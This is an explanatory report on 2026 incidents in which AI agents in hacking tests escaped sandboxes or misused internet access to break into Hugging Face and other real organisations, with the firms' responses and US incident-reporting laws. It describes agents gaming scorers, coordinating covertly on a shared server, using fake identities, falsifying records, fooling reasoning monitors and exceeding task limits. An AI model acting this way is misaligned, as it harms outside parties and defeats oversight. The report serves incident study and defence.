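The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 capture-the-flag exercises. In each one, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards for the test to find out how well the models could hack before it released them. That reason only partly applies to the model that did most of the hacking, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. But a company also has reason to know what an internal model could do inside its own network.

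Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working on difficult problems and to work with other agents. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and some ran for days.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no approved way to contact agents working on other tasks. However, all the sandboxes installed software through the same server, which ran Artifactory, a program made by the software company JFrog. Unlike the sandboxes, Artifactory could reach the internet, so the isolation of every sandbox depended on agents being unable to misuse Artifactory.

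### Warnings from May to early July

Agents began misusing Artifactory two months before the attack. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents then began using Artifactory as a message board too. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access.

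On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, after agents scanned OpenAI's research network. Staff investigated and traced the activity to the test, and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an administrator account that no person had authorised and took the service offline. They then removed the login that all the sandboxes shared, blocked the flaw they had found and built a new copy of the service, which also erased the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

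By then, two groups of staff had seen the message board, a month apart. Yet OpenAI says the board's existence and importance were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the July response. Those leaders treated the episode as a break-in to one piece of software. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the new copy of Artifactory came online, and were leaving each other notes again by that afternoon.

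Erasing the board had not changed the research model. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the new board ran on a model it had trained while the old board and the route to the internet were available. Acting on the late-May warning might have helped more than the July repairs, because it could have stopped the model from learning these habits.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The agents escaped the sandbox by exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities in Artifactory. On 9 July they took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online without requiring a login. The application gave them a base outside OpenAI's network, but they did not break into Modal's own platform.

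The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their test, because it hosts data sets for many AI researchers. On 10 July one of them found 14 working login keys for Hugging Face accounts in a public data set and posted the keys on the message board.

Early on 11 July the same agent found a flaw in how Hugging Face processed data sets that users uploaded. The flaw caused Hugging Face's computers to reveal some of their secret keys. That afternoon another agent used a different flaw in the same service to run commands on one of these computers.

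The service held keys to many other parts of the company. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands in one place to administrator access to several groups of machines. They also obtained keys to Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code and staff messaging system. On 13 July one agent proposed a change to a private code repository, but it never became part of Hugging Face's software.

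The message board made the attack much faster. After an agent posted a working version of the first break-in, hundreds of others stopped their own work and joined within hours. Some began coordinating the rest. Most of the weaknesses were familiar, such as exposed keys and a service with too much access, but few human groups could put hundreds of skilled attackers to work on them in a morning.

### How the companies found out

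Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its notice of 16 July, said the company had detected the intrusion from several signals together, using language models to sort through its security alerts. The company closed the flaws, replaced stolen keys, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues thought that some outside process had probably shut them down, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Had the others not stopped, apparently by accident, the attack might have been much larger on its last day.

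On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. By then, OpenAI's agents were attacking OpenAI again. On 19 July some of them gained full administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. Agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to get back into Artifactory.

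OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual account activity that day, and staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found keys to Hugging Face's systems among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the keys while dealing with an intrusion into its systems. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

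OpenAI found out because the agents also attacked its own systems, in separate actions that OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the break-in to OpenAI on its own, since its records included the name of an OpenAI server.

### How much the agents reached

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security specialist Schneier (2026), quotes Hugging Face's forensic summary, which gives figures for the attacker's actions and the customers affected. The other figures come from OpenAI and from Wijk and colleagues.

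| Measure | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents communicating on the main message board, 8 to 13 July | about 1,200 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Messages and files they posted | over 70,000 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Agents that joined the attack | about 700 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Actions that Hugging Face could reconstruct | about 17,600 | Hugging Face, quoted by Schneier |
| Production workers (programs that process data sets) on which agents ran commands | 41 | OpenAI |
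| Private code repositories copied | 4 | OpenAI |
| Customers' data sets opened | 5 | Hugging Face, quoted by Schneier |

All five data sets seemed to contain material related to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face found that the attack had not affected any other models, data sets, applications or software packages that its customers use. The only customer records the agents read were technical details of searches. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data or its products.

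As with the stolen Microsoft key in 2023, customers suffered much less harm than the intruders' access would have allowed. The agents held keys to production databases in several regions but were looking for material about one test. A criminal with the same access would probably have taken far more.

The reassuring findings mostly concern customers, and Hugging Face itself lost more. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a September study by outside researchers, found that agents had searched the company's internal Slack messages for information about their test and ignored a warning from Hugging Face. The researchers did not need either company's records because the agents had used public websites and data sets to store and pass on information. As a result, some private test data ended up in a public data set.

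### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI named four patterns in the models' behaviour that contributed to the incident: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

The test encouraged the first two. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On these figures, an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to use the board.

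The number of impossible tasks may be higher than 198. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the software in ExploitGym can't be broken into through the specified flaw, which would be at least 269 tasks. If the estimate is right, OpenAI's models produced correct flags for dozens of tasks that had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's scoring would have accepted these flags because it checked only whether they were correct, not how the agent had obtained them.

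OpenAI's training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the incident, it found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the research model's training runs. OpenAI thought the unauthorised communication also came from training, in this case training that taught agents to work together using an approved tool.

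The accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". Hugging Face also believed that the agent was trying to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

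By then the agents didn't need the answers, because within hours of setting up the main message board they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags on 9 July and received full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

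Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. About 60 joined mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Most mentioned both motives. These proportions are rough because an AI model classified the agents and the researchers did not check its work in detail. OpenAI's later account also describes both motives but differs in emphasis.

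The difference still affects how to prevent another attack. If agents break in only to find answers, testers can remove most of the reason to do so by keeping the answers off the internet. But an agent trying to work out how it will be graded could search any system that might contain a clue, and many of these agents had only a vague idea of what Hugging Face might hold.

In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One noted that it had permission to attack only the test's own server. Another gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. A few refused, and one group dropped a plan to email the owner of a private data set after an agent objected that this would be manipulative. Wijk and colleagues searched the records of about 1,300 agents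 and found only a handful that considered alerting a person and none that did. Agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions.

### Security, behaviour or management?

Commentators and the companies have disagreed about what kind of failure this was. The answer affects whether the fix should come from network engineers, the people who train models or the managers who decide when to stop a test.

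There is a good case that network security failed. If the sandboxes had been cut off from the internet, the agents could have cheated without harming anyone else. OpenAI gave them a shared service with an outside connection and, until July, a shared login. It was also testing the models' ability to find unknown flaws, so it should have expected them to find some in that service. By late July, JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws, according to Willison (2026). Hugging Face's security was weak too, since a service that handled strangers' files also held keys to much of the company.

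But a secure sandbox would only have contained the behaviour. Companies can't keep the agents they sell offline, because customers want agents that use the internet. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied about AI. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported calls for OpenAI to explain how the model had rationalised what it did.

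OpenAI's experiments after the incident suggest that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack systems outside the test fell more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for customers, but rare behaviour can still matter when a company runs many agents. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have remained. A single agent found both the exposed login keys and the first flaw at Hugging Face, though seven agents would have had much more trouble exploiting them.

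Management had several chances to prevent the attack. Staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May and let the test continue on 27 June. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of Artifactory, and two days later they restarted the test. OpenAI accepted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the attack, and that some of these warnings "should have triggered an earlier response".

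OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitoring, which uses software to check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It already ran this monitoring on much of its other work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its August version of the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But by then OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from the incident, so the July version might have done less well.

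Critics outside the company have also focused on its responsibility. Schneier asked why the US authorities were not charging OpenAI under the main federal law against hacking, and compared the incident to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped onto the internet. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins gave a possible answer, which is that the crime requires knowingly breaking in and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. He still considered the company's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

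The management failures seem the most avoidable. By 5 July, OpenAI's staff had enough evidence between them to know that the sandbox leaked and that the agents were exploiting the leak together. They could have kept the test switched off without understanding why the models behaved this way or finding every flaw in Artifactory. The causes in training are more worrying over the long term, because they could produce similar behaviour where nobody can simply stop a test.

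### Remedies and their cost

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and removed Artifactory from the test environment. It had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. It then began running risky tests in more strongly isolated sandboxes, with two separate layers of network controls, so that a single flaw should no longer let an agent out.

OpenAI also extended chain-of-thought monitoring to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When the system raises one of its most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule reverses that default, but it would have helped only if the system had rated the alert that severe.

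OpenAI is rewarding models in training when they recognise a broken task and stop safely, and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. It is also setting clearer rules for who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test or approve restarting it.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and requested $100 million worth of computing to build defences against such attacks, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study.

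Much of the harm to OpenAI was delay to its research. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August some research was slowly restarting, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI said the work involved "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't give a figure.

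## July to October 2026: other companies search their own test records

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026 gave other developers a reason to check whether their own models had attacked anyone during a test. Anthropic began checking two days later and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. By 18 September, a British government institute, Meta and Google had also reported testing incidents, and OpenAI had reported another. Most of the break-ins resulted from the same fault at one testing company, Irregular.

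### Anthropic's first search

Anthropic began reviewing records of its hacking tests on 23 July. That day it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular, which had built the tests, and the organisations whose systems Claude had entered. It told the public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

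The review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Models entered the systems of three organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, and four of the six attacked the same organisation. It is unclear how many of the other runs had a working connection, so this rate is a poor guide to how often a model with internet access would attack a real target.

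Two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Without the review, they might never have found out.

Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but did not say which systems it could search for the flag. Claude did have internet access, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular, so it did not have to break out of its sandbox, unlike OpenAI's agents before they attacked Hugging Face. The models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to public use.

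### How each model reacted to signs of a real target

Claude Opus 4.7's task was to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real business. After failing to find the flag in the intended system, it found the real company online and broke in. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In one run it also deleted a user's account. In all four runs, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

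Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. It spent much of the run trying to register an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One of these systems leaked its login details to the model, which used them to enter its owner's database.

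Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it was using was a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and never reversed this conclusion.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it later recognised that the company was real.

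### Anthropic changes its explanation

In its July report, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). On this view, the models had more or less followed instructions, and the false statement about internet access had misled them. Anthropic also noted cautiously that only the newest of the three models had stopped, which would fit a pattern of more advanced models behaving better.

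A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the models as well as the set-up. The full assessment, published on 9 September, found that the models' reasoning was biased, because they read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It also found that they were reckless, or willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic said its July claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, since the only evidence was what Claude had said.

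The new explanation rests on experiments with the records of the three incidents. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run separately, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to have come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion only three times, about 1 per cent of the time. It could evidently recognise a real system, but rarely did so once it had a plan that depended on the system being fake.

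The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but its actions hardly changed. In one exchange, the model estimated a 5 per cent chance that the target was real. When a researcher asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 per cent and continued.

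Opus 4.7, by contrast, already accepted that the company was real but assumed that it had agreed to take part. In replays, extra proof that the company was real made almost no difference to how often the model acted against it, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate from about 69 to 23 per cent.

The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring after researchers replayed the run from the point where it had stopped. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the replays.

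These results make the July explanation hard to defend on its own, but the false statement is still relevant. In one experiment, the researchers inserted a line saying that a server was on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never continued with its original route to publishing the package, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. A truthful prompt might have prevented the worst of the incident. The method has limits, because other AI models classified most of the answers and the replays could not reproduce the original conditions exactly. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, access to the records and to its staff for an independent study.

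Anthropic found no single cause in training, but it is now reasonably confident that it was a mistake to leave out exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on these exercises. It released the other version because employees found it much more usable and the company's tests at the time showed only a small difference in behaviour between the two.

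### A fourth incident and a wider search

The July review relied on an AI agent to search the records, and the agent missed some. Anthropic came across the missed records in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

In this case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. The model recognised this and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's software. It tried to give up seven more times. It also searched for other ways to finish, broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic was less worried by this case than by the others, mainly because the model had tried to stop.

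Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

To find out how other models would behave, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person, in 82 per cent. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent.

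The two newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but worse than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, at 21 and 22 per cent. This doesn't fit the July suggestion that behaviour improves as models advance, and Mythos 5 looks more like an exception than part of a trend. Anthropic warned against relying on the exact rates, because the system running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models also correctly identified the exercise as a simulation.

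### The UK AI Security Institute's 19 events

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, learned of its incident on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later.

AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

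In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created several false identities to pressure the volunteer who approved changes, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert rather than on any technical barrier.

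The agents also helped each other, as OpenAI's had done at Hugging Face. One posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused an access key that another developer's agent had left in public.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools and work as a human attacker would, so no model had escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. Willison wrote that under these conditions the attacks were "entirely unsurprising". AISI largely accepted the point, saying that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough. OpenAI's announcement, four days before the tests began on 25 July, would have been a good occasion to reconsider.

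In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think the challenge had no permitted solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from its tests. The incident was very similar to the one involving Opus 4.7. A fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise. The model also found login details and used them to operate the site. OpenAI published its account on 4 August, alongside its response to AISI's report.

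The next day, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another business and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the break-in and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular described it as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, in a statement quoted in The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*.

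Meta published much less than Anthropic. On 7 August, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company isolates its tests, watches for unusual activity and decides when to reduce a model's safeguards.

The last was Google, which on 18 September confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during one of Irregular's capture-the-flag exercises. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, wrote that the fictional target again had a real company's name. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public source in the other two. According to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, it stopped after identifying the companies as real and reportedly took no information.

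Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, so Google had known for about seven weeks. Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said her team had contacted the affected companies. She also said the incidents showed the importance of training models "to behave responsibly", as quoted in i24NEWS's *Google says Gemini accessed external companies’ systems during cybersecurity test* (2026). Google, like Anthropic, was therefore treating the models' behavior as a problem as well as the open connection.

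### One testing company, four rivals

| Developer and model in Irregular's tests | Organisations entered | What the model did when its target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Hardly considered it and continued |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | Accepted that it was real and continued |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | 1, after 15 systems ran its code | Decided that it was simulated and continued |
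| Anthropic, internal research model | 1 | Decided at first that it was simulated, then stopped |
| OpenAI, model not named | 1 | Took it for part of the exercise |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | 1 | Not reported |
| Google, Gemini | 3 | Stopped |

The table adds up to nine organisations, but the true number may be lower because more than one developer's models may have attacked the same company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described a fictional target that had a real company's name. In the system it entered, Opus 4.7 found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left.

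Four competing developers had bought tests from the same supplier, Irregular, and each had assumed that its models could not get out. The fault lasted for months and led to break-ins in January and May, but neither Irregular nor any of its customers noticed until Anthropic checked in July.

This is another example of the shared component problem. Because all four developers used the same testing company, Irregular, one mistake there exposed all of them.

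Sharing a supplier also helped once someone found the fault. Anthropic's call on 27 July led Irregular to search its records, warn its other customers within days and repair the tests for all of them. With four separate testing companies, finding the fault at one would not have shown whether the others had it too.

It is less clear how much of the blame belongs to Irregular. Meta blamed Irregular in its statement. Anthropic said that both sides could have checked the connections before the tests or monitored the records during them, and that it would make fixes as if the responsibility were its own. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that the tests normally had internet access. If so, this was partly a failure of communication, and a developer that had asked about this in January might have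 prevented all of the incidents.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described Anthropic's incidents as a problem in the supply chain for testing "rather than four independent model failures". That is right about how the models reached the internet, but it doesn't explain why they attacked what they found there or why only some of them stopped.

Two of the summer's incidents were unrelated to Irregular's fault. OpenAI's agents had used unknown software flaws to get out and attack Hugging Face, and AISI had left its connection open deliberately. But as in several of the Irregular cases, the agents were stuck. Opus 4.7 couldn't find its flag, the research model's target had disappeared, Opus 4.6 had broken its own target, and the Hugging Face attackers were mostly discussing tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. An open connection gave the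 models a way out, but they usually began looking for one after the permitted route had failed.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 9 October Anthropic reported another group of unintended actions, this time on websites. The best known involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, which was assigned to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a tip through the police department's online form. The tip described a sighting of someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

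Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. Any such list will leave something out, and a careful person would not need a rule against inventing evidence for a murder investigation.

The police said that the tip went to spam and nobody passed it to investigators. They were still angry, and reminded Anthropic that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", as quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The department called the 81-day delay "unacceptable".

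Anthropic had meant the model to use live websites, so this was not a failure of isolation, nor was it a hacking test. The same report described Claude models exploiting flaws in outside servers and bypassing restrictions to reach data that the owners charge for. In September, Anthropic had said that its search of 481 million records found no further incidents as serious as the four break-ins. The October cases may have been less serious, or in records that the search did not cover.

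### New practices for tests

Anthropic responded to the October findings by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". After the July incidents, it had paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers. Those tests had resumed by the end of August, under practices that Anthropic asked every outside tester of unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to.

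Under these practices, a hacking test runs by default in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and the tester checks this before every test. The tester also has the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision. Software monitors the test and stops it if the model goes outside its limits.

The instructions must say which systems the model may attack and state limits as orders rather than facts. If a model is told "You do not have internet access" but somebody's mistake has given it access, a model that believes the statement has grounds for treating real systems as fake. The order "You should not access the internet" would still apply despite the mistake.

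Anthropic's own experiments suggest that such orders may become less effective during a long run. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when researchers reminded it of its limits immediately before a harmful step, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The real run lasted almost 1,900 actions. An order given at the start might work better than these figures suggest, because the model would read it before settling on a plan, but the researchers did not test this.

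Testers must also confirm that each exercise has a solution. This would help with badly designed tasks but not with all the cases from 2026, because the research model and the early Opus 4.6 both lost their targets after the test had begun. Giving the models a working way to end the task might have helped more. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and allowed it to end the task if the environment failed, the model did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

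When Anthropic used the Mythos 5 incident to test one of its systems for reviewing records after the event, the system flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. The model's repeated claims that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and kept only its actions and their results, the same system flagged about half. Developers who monitor reasoning, as OpenAI has done more widely since the Hugging Face attack, may therefore need a second check that ignores it. Anthropic said that its new real-time monitors, which block attempts to leave a sandbox, reliably caught the behaviour.

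AISI now requires a reason for giving a model internet access, and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. These changes will make its tests somewhat less realistic, because human attackers can use the whole internet. OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on limits, monitoring and stopping rules, and to bring together developers, government institutes and testing companies to work on common practices. Irregular said it had fixed the known faults and was writing a guide to running such tests safely that OpenAI planned to contribute to.

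## 2025 to 2026: laws that require reports, and the incident they did not cover

California's SB 53, the first American law of its kind, began requiring reports of serious AI safety incidents in January 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that July, but state officials later said that the break-in fell below the law's threshold. New York and Illinois have passed laws that use California's wording to define a reportable incident and take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules are broader, but lawyers disagree about whether they apply to models still in testing.

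### What California requires

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

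The report only has to give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so the victim of an incident could report it.

These reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so outsiders will learn little from them. From January 2027, the Office must give the legislature and governor a yearly summary that does not name companies.

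Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no penalty if they fail to do so. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. It expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

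SB 53 also requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that covers the protection of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its own models internally, including models that get around oversight. A company that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty as one that fails to report, so the attorney general could act against a company for poor security even after an incident that nobody had to report.

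### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The first kind is unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, which counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

The second is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

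"Loss of control of a frontier model" is the third kind, and again somebody must have died or suffered an injury.

Only the fourth requires no harm, but its conditions are narrow. It covers an incident only if the model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and does so in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

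The 24-hour deadline doesn't widen any of this, because it applies only to an incident that already fits the definition.

### Stolen weights when nobody is hurt

Someone could therefore copy all the weights of a leading model, and SB 53 would not require the developer to report it. If the thief used the copy to hurt people a year later, the developer would have to report the theft only if it could connect the two events, and by then it would be too late for the state to warn anyone.

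The financial loss would not make the theft reportable either. Weights might well be worth more than $1 billion, and SB 53 counts intangible property, but its catastrophe category requires the model itself to have done something dangerous, and a person copying a file doesn't meet that condition. The fourth category might cover a model that deceived its developer to copy out its own weights.

The part of the same act that protects whistleblowers has a broader definition, which counts access to weights or their theft if it leads to death, injury, or "damage to, or loss of, property". But that definition only helps decide which employees are protected, those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, and doesn't require the company to report anything.

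### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and the legislature took up the amendments in January 2026, according to the law firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of an incident but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. That period can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

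Illinois also copied the definition and set a 72-hour reporting deadline. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, requires developers to report to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general. From 2028, large developers must also have a yearly independent audit and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The audit covers a company's safety framework and related disclosures. It doesn't directly check whether the company reported its incidents, although the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to them.

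These changes would give a state earlier notice and stronger penalties, but only for the incidents that California already covers.

### The European Union

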